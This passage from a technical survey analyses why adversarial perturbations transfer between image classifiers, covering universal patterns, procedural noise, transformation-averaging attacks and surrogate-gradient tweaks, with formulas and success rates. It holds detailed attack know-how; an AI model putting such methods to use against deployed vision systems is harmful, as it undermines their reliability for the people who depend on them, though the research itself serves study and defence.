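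### Stripes that excite early filters

The geometry of one network's boundary does not explain why other networks are vulnerable to the same pattern. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the cause in the early layers. If $f_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$, a small perturbation $v$ changes it by about $J_i(x)\,v$, where $J_i(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. They looked for the pattern that disturbs the layer most over a batch of images:

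$$
\max_v\;\sum_j\|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v\|_\infty=10 .
$$

The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, which reduces to an ordinary singular vector when both norms are Euclidean. The formula doesn't use labels or the network's final prediction.

The vertical-edge filter from the first section shows why such a pattern can work on any image. Faint vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, can be added to alternately brighten and darken the image by $\epsilon$. Pixels two columns apart then change in opposite directions, so the filter's response shifts up or down by $6\epsilon$, the maximum possible, everywhere in the image. The shift is the same for every image because the filter is linear, and it occurs everywhere because the layer applies the same weights at every position.

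At $\epsilon=10/255$, the stripes change the filter's response by only 0.24, compared with a response of 3 at a full black-to-white edge. If a ReLU and global average pooling directly follow the filter, however, the stripes have the larger effect. In an otherwise plain image 224 pixels wide, the full edge produces a response of 3 in two columns, which averages about 0.03 over the image. The stripes produce 0.24 in half of all columns, which averages 0.12. In this toy network, the nearly invisible stripes therefore have about the same effect as four full edges. Any other network with a similar edge filter would respond to them too.

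Real networks have many more layers, yet the experiments fit this picture fairly well. Khrulkov and Oseledets used only 64 photographs, and layers near the input generally gave the most effective patterns, which looked like dense textures of edges. They tested the best pattern from each network on 50,000 images, with these fooling rates in per cent:

| Pattern made on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
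|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| VGG-19 | 60 | 60 | 47 |
| ResNet-50 | 39 | 38 | 44 |

The VGG-19 pattern fooled both other networks more often than their own patterns did. This makes sense if all the patterns disturb edge detection and the VGG-19 pattern happens to do it best, but would be odd if they exploited flaws peculiar to each network. The study has no random-noise control, but Mopuri and colleagues found that random noise of the same size fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 less than 9 per cent of the time.

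### Patterns made without images

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, dispensed with photographs altogether. They fed the pattern $\delta$ into a trained network on its own and adjusted it to make the filters respond as strongly as possible in every convolutional layer, by minimising

$$
-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar l_i(\delta),
$$

where $\bar l_i$ is the average response in layer $i$ after ReLU. When someone adds the pattern to a photograph, these spurious responses compete with the ones that the object produces. At a limit of 10, the patterns fooled other networks 41.3 per cent of the time on average. Mopuri and colleagues later raised this to 45.1 per cent, partly by optimising the pattern on top of random noise with the same average and range of brightness as photographs.

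One hybrid network uses fixed wavelet filters in its first layers instead of learned ones. Patterns made on VGG-13 fooled it 29 to 34 per cent of the time, compared with 35 to 44 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18. Learned early filters may therefore add to the weakness, but much of it remains without them. Wavelets are also small striped filters applied at every position, so this result is not evidence against convolution as a cause.

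### Noise from computer graphics

All these patterns came from a trained network. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) instead used procedural noise, which graphics programs generate from a formula to imitate natural textures. Gabor noise adds up copies of a small striped patch scattered across the image. The patches have the same form as the Gabor filters that recur in the first layers of convolutional networks. Perlin noise interpolates smoothly between random slopes on a grid, and the paper's version uses a sine function to turn the result into winding bands.

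Co and colleagues generated 1,000 patterns of each type with a limit of 16 and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted every wrong label, so the rates include ordinary errors. Inception-v3 mislabelled 22.3 per cent of the unaltered photographs. With random noise that moved every pixel by the full 16 steps, the median error was 27.0 per cent. It was 49.1 per cent with Gabor noise and 57.7 per cent with Perlin noise. The patterns that worked well on one network usually worked well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80. One Perlin pattern had these error rates, in per cent:

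| Network | Unaltered photographs | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4 | 86.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 77.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.3 | 73.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1 | 58.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 20.1 | 45.9 |

This was the most effective of the 1,000 Perlin patterns on Inception-v3, so the medians are a better guide to what an untested pattern can do. The study's highest figure, 98.3 per cent on VGG-19, is the share of images fooled by at least one of the 1,000 Perlin patterns. Random noise reached 57.1 per cent by that generous standard.

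Gabor noise worked, as the architectural explanation predicts, but Perlin noise worked better even though its bands look less like first-layer filters. Closely spaced bands worked best for Perlin noise on the ordinarily trained networks, while widely spaced stripes worked best for Gabor noise, so a general sensitivity to high frequencies cannot explain all of the results. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) reports still stronger attacks with two other kinds of procedural noise, on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet.

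### Replacing fine detail

A more direct test of sensitivity to fine detail comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*. They blurred a photograph to remove its fine detail, then added the fine detail of a drawing made of small repeated sets of concentric circles. If $B$ is the blur, $x$ the photograph and $p$ the drawing, the altered image is

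$$
x^{adv}=\operatorname{clip}_\epsilon\big(B(x)+p-B(p)\big),
$$

where the clipping step keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attack needs no network, training images or queries. Its average success rate depended heavily on the limit:

| Limit, of 255 steps | Victims | Average success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5 | ten ImageNet networks | 98.1 |
| 16 | the same ten | 88.7 |
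| 10 | nine networks that identify types of bird, car or aircraft | 38.9 |

The often-quoted 98 per cent thus requires changes more than 1.5 times the usual size, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a rate for random noise at that size. The result at size 16 is more informative. All ten networks had classified the original images correctly, so ordinary errors do not inflate it, and in tests by Co and colleagues, random noise of that size added less than five percentage points to Inception-v3's error rate. Zhang and colleagues also found that random noise worked better when it was constant along each row of pixels, forming stripes, than when every pixel varied independently.

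Two further comparisons suggest that the repeated circles cause most of the errors. Adding them without first blurring the photograph still fooled the networks 84.7 per cent of the time. Replacing the drawing with any of four natural photographs reduced the average fooling rate to between 26 and 39 per cent, even for photographs rich in texture.

In the same study, MI-FGSM perturbations computed on four different convolutional surrogates had average success rates of only 43 to 65 per cent against the other networks, while circles drawn without any surrogate did better. A perturbation can therefore fool many convolutional networks without following the gradients of a similar one, so high transfer is weaker evidence that the surrogate and victim are closely similar.

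### Training data as a rival cause

Co and colleagues suggest that their patterns transfer because the networks share convolutional layers, a learning algorithm and ImageNet. These experiments mostly cannot separate the effects of the three, but ImageNet is a plausible cause because some of its categories are textures or repeated patterns. When the circles fooled ResNet-152, it labelled the image "shower curtain" 76 per cent of the time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that shower curtains in ImageNet often have similar repeated circles. Networks often labelled Perlin noise "brain coral".

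Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that universal patterns push most images towards a few dominant labels. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) bases an attack on this observation, treating the pattern as an image with its own content. If a pattern works because it looks like a category that every attacked network has learned, shared training data explain its success at least as well as convolution does. This cannot be the full explanation, because for about 80 per cent of Perlin patterns, no single label was assigned to more than a tenth of the images.

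Mopuri and Garg tested the role of data by taking patterns made on ImageNet networks and applying them to networks of the same design trained on Places-205, a collection of photographs of scenes. They report only how much each fooling rate changed. The last column below assumes that every change was a fall, and the ImageNet rates for fitted patterns come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues:

| Network | Pattern | Trained on ImageNet, per cent | Trained on Places-205, per cent |
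|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | fitted to photographs | 78 | 59 |
| VGG-16 | made without photographs | 47 | 43 |
| GoogLeNet | fitted to photographs | 79 | 54 |
| GoogLeNet | made without photographs | 56 | 50 |

Mopuri and Garg stress that the patterns made without photographs lost less of their effect, but the fitted patterns kept more than two-thirds of theirs and still had higher rates. The weakness therefore does not depend on ImageNet's particular images and categories, though both collections consist of ordinary photographs, and a network may learn similar edges and textures from either. The bird, car and aircraft networks are a weaker control because such networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet.

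*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) instead trained surrogates on at most 20 images. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues at a limit of 25.5, perturbations from ResNets trained in the ordinary way on these small sets succeeded only 18.7 per cent of the time. Perturbations from convolutional networks that had learned to turn each image into a typical member of its class succeeded 68.7 per cent of the time. A useful surrogate therefore needs more than a convolutional design, but it does not need the victim's large training set.

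Training may create a common weakness very early. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, started two networks from independent random weights and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after each training step. The perturbations began to align within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy had improved. This suggests that the common weakness comes from something simpler than knowledge of the categories, and that architecture alone does not make the perturbations align.

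Convolution may make this weakness easy to acquire, but training can also remove most of it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a limit of 16, the circles fooled an ordinary ResNet-152 on 87.6 per cent of images. An adversarially trained version mislabelled 14.5 per cent of unaltered images and only 20.7 per cent of altered ones, even though the researchers had enlarged the circles to suit such models.

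None of these studies tested its patterns on a network without convolution, which would be the most direct control. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes universality as a fundamental property of adversarial examples and not a product of particular architectures, because researchers have also found universal patterns for object detection and image segmentation. But those tasks don't necessarily involve different architectures. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches designed to fool convolutional object detectors also fool transformer classifiers. However, the patches are plainly visible, and the study leaves a comparison with random patches to future work, so some of their effect may come from covering part of the picture.

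## Attacks that average over transformed images

A universal pattern works on many photographs because its designers fitted it to many. An attacker with only one photograph can do something similar by fitting the perturbation to altered copies of the photograph, such as resized, shifted or bent ones. A perturbation that fools the surrogate on all these copies should depend less on how that network processes one exact arrangement of pixels.

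In formal terms, the attacker chooses a random transformation $T$ and maximises the average loss over it:

$$
\max_{x'}\;\mathbb E_T\big[J(T(x'),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .
$$

Each step then follows the average gradient over the copies. The rest of the attack is usually MI-FGSM.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from training, where developers randomly crop and resize photographs to keep a network from overfitting them. Transformed copies should likewise keep a perturbation from overfitting the surrogate. Using the copies can also substitute for having extra surrogates, because applying $T$ and then the network amounts to running a new network on $x$, with $T$ as its first step and the old weights. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink*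 (2025) takes this second view, and notes that most explanations neglect how the surrogate's first layers respond to the copies.

### Changing size and brightness

At each step, Xie and colleagues' diverse inputs method (DIM) has a 50% chance of enlarging a 299-pixel image to a random width of up to 329 pixels and placing it at a random position in a black 330-pixel frame. This assumes invariance to small changes in scale and position. DIM computes only one gradient per step, so the averaging happens over successive steps. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer.

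The scale-invariant method (SIM) changes an image's brightness rather than its size. The original version divides every pixel value by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and averages the gradients of the five resulting copies, on the assumption that a darker picture still shows the same object. This invariance has little to do with convolution. In any ReLU network without bias terms, halving every input halves every logit and leaves the predicted label unchanged, whether the layers are convolutional or fully connected.

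### How averaging over shifts becomes smoothing

The translation-invariant method (TIM) does rely on a property of convolutional networks. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They wanted to average gradients over all shifts of up to $k$ pixels in each direction. That takes $(2k+1)^2$ gradients per step, or 225 for $k=7$, so they looked for a faster way to compute the average.

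Write $T_s$ for a shift by $s$ pixels, $w_s$ for the weight of that shift, and $G(x)$ for the input gradient at image $x$. A shift only moves pixels around, so by the chain rule the gradient computed at the shifted image has to move back by the same amount:

$$
\nabla_x\sum_s w_s\,J(T_sx,y)=\sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}\,G(T_sx).
$$

Dong, Pang and colleagues then assume that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is almost the same as the gradient at the original, $G(T_sx)\approx G(x)$. The sum becomes

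$$
\sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}\,G(x)=W*G(x),
$$

where $W$ is a filter made of the weights $w_s$. A single gradient, smoothed with this filter, replaces all 225. They chose Gaussian weights, which give large shifts less influence, and used a filter of 15 by 15 pixels against defended models and 7 by 7 against ordinary ones.

They justified the assumption by arguing that convolutional networks are approximately shift invariant. To check this, they shifted 1,000 photographs by up to ten pixels and found that the average loss of four networks changed only gradually. But this test measured the loss, not the gradient, and an average over 1,000 photographs can hide large changes in individual ones.

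### What exact invariance would imply

Suppose that the surrogate is exactly shift-invariant, so that $J(T_sx,y)=J(x,y)$ for every image. Differentiating both sides gives

$$
T_{-s}\,G(T_sx)=G(x),\qquad\text{or}\qquad G(T_sx)=T_s\,G(x).
$$

Under exact translation invariance, the gradient shifts with the image, whereas TIM's derivation relies on the gradient staying in place. Both can hold for all shifts only if the gradient is uniform across the image. Under exact invariance, shifting each gradient back would also restore the original gradient, and averaging these identical gradients would leave it unchanged because the weights add up to one. The attack would then be the same as plain MI-FGSM but require 225 times the computation.

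For example, a row of four pixels with its ends joined might have a gradient of 2, 2, −1, 2, with shifts of −1, 0 and 1 weighted ¼, ½ and ¼. If the network is exactly shift-invariant, averaging over real shifts leaves the gradient unchanged, but TIM's filter changes it to 2, 1.25, 0.5, 1.25. The third value is now positive, so the attack moves that pixel in the same direction as its neighbours. To a first approximation, the surrogate's loss rises by $5\epsilon$ instead of $7\epsilon$. Smoothing therefore removes fine detail from the perturbation but also reduces its effect on the surrogate.

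The smoothed gradient also has an exact interpretation that doesn't assume invariance. $T_{-s}G(x)$ is the derivative of $J(x+T_s\delta,y)$ with respect to $\delta$ at $\delta=0$, where the photograph stays still and only the perturbation moves. At its first step, TIM therefore optimizes for a perturbation that still works when shifted a few pixels. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) pursues a similar goal deliberately, by making the perturbation itself locally invariant. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and $\epsilon$ between 8/255 and 12/255, this improved MI-FGSM more than raising $\epsilon$ by 2/255 did.

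The argument about exact invariance applies to any transformation $T$. If the loss is the same for $x$ and $T(x)$ at every image $x$, the gradients of the two losses with respect to $x$ are also the same, so including the transformed copy doesn't change the average gradient. For these attacks to work, the transformation must leave the object recognisable but still change the surrogate's loss.

### How real surrogates react

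*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) measured this reaction for DIM by averaging a ResNet-50's gradient over 20 resized and padded copies and subtracting the ordinary gradient. The difference was 93 per cent as long as the ordinary gradient, whereas it would be zero for an exactly invariant network.

They also tested real shifts and resizing separately, using two ordinarily trained surrogates and three victims. Without any transformation, the average success rate was 47.3 per cent. Resizing alone raised it to 53.0 per cent, shifting alone to 57.1 per cent, and both together to 60.2 per cent. Real shifts would not have helped if the networks were exactly shift-invariant.

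Much of the benefit seems to come from removing noise. An ordinary network's input gradient changes a good deal when the image changes slightly, so a single gradient contains a lot of accidental variation. Averaging over 20 copies reduced the variance for all six ordinary networks, and for ResNet-50 it fell to 6 per cent of a single gradient's variance. Stride may be one source of the noise, but Jiang and Chen did not test that.

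Adversarially trained networks have steadier gradients, and for eight of the nine that Jiang and Chen measured, the random copies added more variance than they removed. DIM made such surrogates less effective. It lowered the average success rate of one adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 76.0 to 65.7 per cent, while raising that of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 44.0 to 58.6 per cent. TIM's filter reduced success even more. Against Swin-B, the adversarially trained surrogate succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time without transformations, 60.7 per cent with DIM at half the steps and 49.2 per cent with TIM. Real shifts lowered the success rates of adversarially trained surrogates by only about two percentage points on average, which is further evidence that the filter approximates them poorly.

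Gradient noise does not explain all of the results. The ninth network, a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of 8/255, had gradients as noisy as an ordinary network's, and averaging removed most of that noise, but DIM still lowered the network's success rate by 6.6 points.

### Rearranging and bending the image

Later attacks change parts of the image separately. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) explains that this breaks up the relationships within the image. BSR assumes that models are invariant to the arrangement and orientation of an object's parts. This is reasonable for large blocks, since the ordinary ResNet-50 in the shuffling tests by Burgert and colleagues classified images well when the shuffled pieces were large, though badly when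 they were small. The vision transformer did better with both sizes, so this invariance is not unique to convolutional networks either.

Lin, Luo and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, treat the image like a rubber sheet. Their attack, DeCoWA, assumes that an object remains recognisable when its outlines bend a little. Each copy takes three operations:

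1. Nudge nine control points in random directions and move the pixels between them smoothly.
2. Adjust the nudges by one gradient step that lowers the surrogate's loss, so that the warp does not destroy the object.
3. Compute the gradient that raises the loss on the adjusted copy.

The attack averages over 15 such copies per step. Each copy requires two gradients, one for the warp and one for the image, so a ten-step attack computes about 300 gradients, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

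### OPS and the cost of many copies

*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that earlier attacks had tried few transformations and few combinations of them. The strongest attack of this kind in the 2026 benchmark is operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS), from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It combines random transformations with random noise.

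*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) gives pseudocode for a variant. At each step, the attack draws $N_e$ small random perturbations and adds each one to the current image. It then applies $N_p$ randomly chosen transformations to each result, computes a gradient for every copy, and averages these with the gradient of the unaltered image. One step therefore needs

$$
N_eN_p+1
$$

gradients. With ten perturbations and ten transformations, for example, that is 101 per step and 1,010 over ten steps, about a hundred times the cost of MI-FGSM. Guo and colleagues report that OPS beats earlier leading methods on cost as well as success, but those methods also average over many copies.

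The number of copies can matter as much as the choice of transformation. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes DEM, an attack similar to DIM that averages over several copies with different resizing factors at every step. DEM's average success rate was 68.1 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent for DIM, although the two use much the same kind of transformation. The benchmark does not give every attack the same number of gradients, so its ranking partly reflects how much computation each attack uses.

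### Results by type of victim

These are the benchmark's success rates, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The convolutional column averages VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the transformer column averages ViT, PiT and Swin. The last column covers all 13 models, including the surrogate.

| Attack | Assumed invariance | Convolutional | Transformers | Five defences | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
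| MI-FGSM | none | 49.6 | 21.7 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| TIM | small shifts | 47.9 | 16.9 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| SIM | brightness | 62.2 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 47.9 |
| DIM | size and position | 64.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 49.6 |
| BSR | arrangement of parts | 94.4 | 73.0 | 54.3 | 74.0 |
| DeCoWA | local shape | 96.9 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| OPS | several at once | 98.7 | 94.1 | 82.0 | 91.2 |

TIM's average success rate is almost the same as MI-FGSM's because large gains and losses cancel out. Using TIM instead of MI-FGSM lowered the success rate against Swin from 28.1 to 19.0 per cent, but raised it against diffusion purification from 13.3 to 32.3 per cent. Smoothing is a natural explanation for the gain, because the noise that diffusion purification adds obscures fine detail more easily than broad patterns.

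The loss on Swin is harder to explain. Perturbations computed on transformers have lower frequencies, so a smoother perturbation might be expected to work better on Swin. Either the filter removed detail that Swin uses, or matching the frequency is not enough for transfer.

### Convolutional biases or variety

Lin and colleagues argue that scale and shift augmentation exploits the invariances of convolution, and so helps a perturbation transfer to other convolutional networks more than to transformers. In their tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average accuracy under DIM was 20.5 per cent for four convolutional networks and 48.2 per cent for eight transformers and hybrids. The figures were 21.1 and 47.8 per cent under SIM, and 35.2 and 61.6 per cent under TIM. Transformers were harder to fool, but this is also true of plain MI-FGSM. These tests have no result for MI-FGSM without a transformation,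 so they cannot show how much each transformation helped.

The benchmark includes the missing baseline, and its results support the claim only for TIM. DIM raised the success rate by 15.2 points on convolutional victims and 15.8 points on transformers, and SIM raised it by 12.7 and 13.3 points. TIM lowered it by 1.7 points on convolutional victims and 4.8 points on transformers.

Jiang and Chen found the same pattern for DIM with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

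| Victim | Without DIM, per cent | With DIM, per cent | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 14.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 16.3 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 13.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 14.3 |

The first column also suggests that age and training do not fully explain why convolutional victims are easier to fool than transformers, although one modern network is weak evidence. The rate for that network, ConvNeXt-B, was closer to Inception-v3's than to Swin-B's. Correcting the rates for ordinary errors would narrow the gap with Inception-v3 further, because Inception-v3 mislabelled 24 per cent of 500 unaltered photographs and ConvNeXt-B mislabelled 16 per cent.

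Jiang and Chen tested another five ordinarily trained surrogates, including the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and DIM raised the success rate of attacks from every one by between 9.8 and 23.3 points. DIM should do little for a transformer if it depends on convolution in the surrogate, so a general reduction in gradient noise explains these gains better than a convolutional invariance does.

Lin and colleagues' other argument, that changing local shape makes perturbations transfer across model families, has more support. DeCoWA and BSR both raised the success rate on transformers by more than 40 points. However, DEM, which only resizes and pads, reached 61.0 per cent on the same three transformers, not far below DeCoWA's 66.4 per cent. Local changes probably help, but much of the improvement since DIM seems to come from averaging over more copies and varying them more.

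## Attacks that change the surrogate's gradients, features or training

The attacker has full control of the surrogate, so besides transforming the image, they can alter how the network computes gradients, attack one of its middle layers instead of its output, or retrain it. Several of these methods act on components found in most convolutional networks, such as ReLU, pooling and residual connections. If the methods exploit something that only convolutional networks share, they should help much more against convolutional victims than against transformers.

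### Favouring the residual connections

The derivative of a residual block, $z_{i+1}=z_i+F(z_i)$, is $1+F'$. The 1 comes from the residual connection, or skip connection, and $F'$ comes from the convolutions. Treating the derivatives as plain numbers, three successive blocks multiply the gradient by

$$
(1+F_1')(1+F_2')(1+F_3').
$$

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each path the gradient can take, because in each block it can pass either through the convolutions or around them.

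Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, proposed the skip gradient method (SGM), which multiplies the gradient by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 whenever it passes through a block's convolutions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\prod_{i=1}^{3}(1+\gamma F_i')=1&+\gamma(F_1'+F_2'+F_3')\\
&+\gamma^2(F_1'F_2'+F_1'F_3'+F_2'F_3')+\gamma^3F_1'F_2'F_3'.
\end{aligned}
$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, the path around all three blocks keeps a weight of 1. The three paths through one block each have a weight of 0.5, the three paths through two blocks each have 0.25, and the path through all three has 0.125. The surrogate's predictions do not change, and the attack needs no extra computation.

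SGM can reverse the direction in which the attack moves a pixel. If the three derivatives are 1, −1.5 and 1, the ordinary product is 2 × (−0.5) × 2 = −2, while SGM gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.56. To a first approximation, the reversed step lowers the surrogate's loss. SGM therefore weakens the attack on the surrogate, and it helps only if the new direction works better on other networks.

In tests it often did. Wu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 and found that ignoring the gradient through the convolutions of its last two blocks raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 52.5 to 62.1 per cent. They then compared ten-step PGD with and without SGM, using $\gamma=0.5$ and Inception-v3 as the victim. The success rates, in per cent, included these:

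| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6 | 44.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0 | 65.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer better when the surrogate has more skip connections. Among the four ResNets, this holds only with SGM, since plain PGD did about equally well on all of them. The number of connections also cannot be the only factor, because ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have 16 residual blocks, yet their SGM results differ by almost seven points.

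SGM does not depend on convolution. Wang, Mo and colleagues extended it to vision transformers in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024). Each transformer block has one residual connection around the attention step and another around the small fully connected network, so a gradient path through both the attention step and the network is weighted by $\gamma^2$. They also adapted the method to Inception networks, which have parallel branches of different lengths instead of residual connections, and report better transfer in almost all cases. They note that the attack still needs some gradient from the longer paths, because the skip connections alone provide very little information about the image.

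### Gradients that ReLU and pooling cut off

ReLU's derivative is zero for any negative input, so if a unit's input is −0.1, the ordinary gradient does not reflect that a small perturbation could switch the unit on. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) addresses this with linear backpropagation (LinBP), which runs the image through the network as usual but computes the gradient as if some of the ReLUs were absent. The method draws on the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave too much like linear functions. If that is right, perturbations computed from a more linear gradient should transfer better.

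In a residual block, removing the ReLU changes the size of the gradient through the convolutions but not the size of the gradient through the skip connection. LinBP therefore rescales the gradient through the convolutions to keep the two in balance.

LinBP treats a unit that is only just off in the same way as one that no small perturbation could switch on. The backward propagation attack (BPA), published in 2023, distinguishes between them. As Wang and colleagues describe it in their benchmark, BPA replaces the derivative of ReLU with that of SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape:

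| Input to the unit | Ordinary gradient | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 1 | −0.03 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 |

BPA also changes max pooling, which normally passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. For a window containing 2, 1.9, 0 and 0, the first position gets the whole gradient, although a tiny perturbation could make the second value the largest. BPA instead distributes the gradient with a softmax, which in its simplest form would give the four positions weights of 0.46, 0.42, 0.06 and 0.06.

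ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, but it is near the input and reduces maps from 112 by 112 to 56 by 56. Each output passes its gradient back to a single position in the larger map, so at most a quarter of those positions normally receive any gradient.

### A surrogate with less downsampling

SGM, LinBP and BPA leave the surrogate's predictions unchanged. In *Blurred-Dilated Method for Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Deng, Wu and colleagues instead rebuilt the surrogate. They argue that downsampling discards fine detail, and that different networks discard different parts of it. A surrogate that keeps more detail should therefore lead the attack to damage more of the low-level features that other networks use.

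A standard ResNet-50 halves the width of its feature maps five times, from 224 to 7. The modified version halves it only three times, so its last maps are 28 by 28. It also blurs the maps before discarding positions, as Zhang (2019) proposed. Because less downsampling shrinks the receptive fields of later layers, most of the later 3 by 3 filters use dilation, which skips every other position so that each filter covers a 5 by 5 area. Deng and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on ImageNet to recover its accuracy.

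With MI-FGSM, this surrogate did much better than the original. The table gives average success rates over seven other convolutional networks, in per cent:

| Attack from ResNet-50 | $\epsilon=16/255$ | $\epsilon=4/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, original network | 68.9 | 26.7 |
| MI-FGSM with LinBP | 84.2 | 34.3 |
| MI-FGSM, blurred and dilated network | 95.3 | 56.8 |

These rates are best compared within the study, because its plain MI-FGSM attack fooled Inception-v3 67.0 per cent of the time, while the same attack succeeded 37.4 per cent of the time in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

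A further experiment casts doubt on the explanation. Average success was 69.9 per cent with only the dilated filters, just one point above the original network, and 85.4 per cent with only the blur. The complete version averaged 91.0 per cent here, somewhat less than in the main comparison. The blur therefore produced most of the gain, even though it removes fine detail. It may help by making the network less sensitive to exactly which pixels survive subsampling, and so making the gradient less specific to that network.

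The method helped much less on CIFAR-10, where networks downsample fewer times and transfer was already better. At $\epsilon=4/255$, the average success rate of attacks from a ResNet-20 rose only from 48.1 to 53.6 per cent. This fits the view that downsampling is part of the problem. Deng and colleagues tested only convolutional victims, so their results don't show whether the modified surrogate also works better against transformers.

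### Attacking a middle layer

An attack on the classification loss usually pushes an image towards the class the surrogate ranks second, which may differ in another network. For a picture of a cat, one network might rank "dog" second and another "fox". An attack on a middle layer may depend less on the surrogate's ranking, because that layer comes before the final comparison between classes. An attack on a very early layer, however, may alter edges and colours without affecting the features that identify the object.

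The intermediate-level attack (ILA), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2019, begins with the perturbation $\delta_0$ from an ordinary attack. If $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, this perturbation changes it by $f_l(x+\delta_0)-f_l(x)$. ILA then looks for a new perturbation that pushes the layer further in the same direction:

$$
\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big[f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\big]\cdot\big[f_l(x+\delta_0)-f_l(x)\big].
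$$

Suppose the first perturbation changes two features by 1 and 0.5. A new perturbation that changes them by 3 and 1 scores 3.5, while one that changes them by 0 and 2 scores 1. The surrogate's later layers influence the choice of $\delta_0$ but not the second stage.

The feature importance-aware attack (FIA), from 2021, concentrates on features that support the correct label. It hides random pixels of the image many times and computes how the score $s_y$ of the true class depends on each feature. With $M$ as the random mask, it averages these gradients and then reduces the weighted sum of the features:

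$$
\bar g=\mathbb E_M\!\left[\frac{\partial s_y(M\odot x)}{\partial f_l(M\odot x)}\right],\qquad
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\bar g\cdot f_l(x+\delta).
$$

The attack suppresses features with positive weights, which support the true class, and strengthens those with negative weights, which count against it. Averaging over masks is meant to remove weights that depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

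In the benchmark, both attacks did clearly better than plain MI-FGSM on VGG-16, where ILA fooled the model 68.7 per cent of the time and FIA 71.2 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for MI-FGSM. On ViT, ILA's rate was 12.8 per cent and FIA's 12.6 per cent, slightly below MI-FGSM's 14.5 per cent but within the sampling error. Results on the other victims did not split consistently between convolutional networks and transformers. Both attacks did four or five percentage points better than MI-FGSM on Swin, a transformer, while ILA did four points worse on the convolutional Inception-v3.

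The middle layers of a ResNet may still have something in common with a basic transformer, despite the results on ViT. BFA, a later attack that builds on FIA, takes its weights from images produced during the attack and treats supporting and opposing features separately. It fooled VGG-16 94.1 per cent of the time and ViT 52.7 per cent. The choice of features within a layer therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of a middle layer.

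### Slightly robust surrogates

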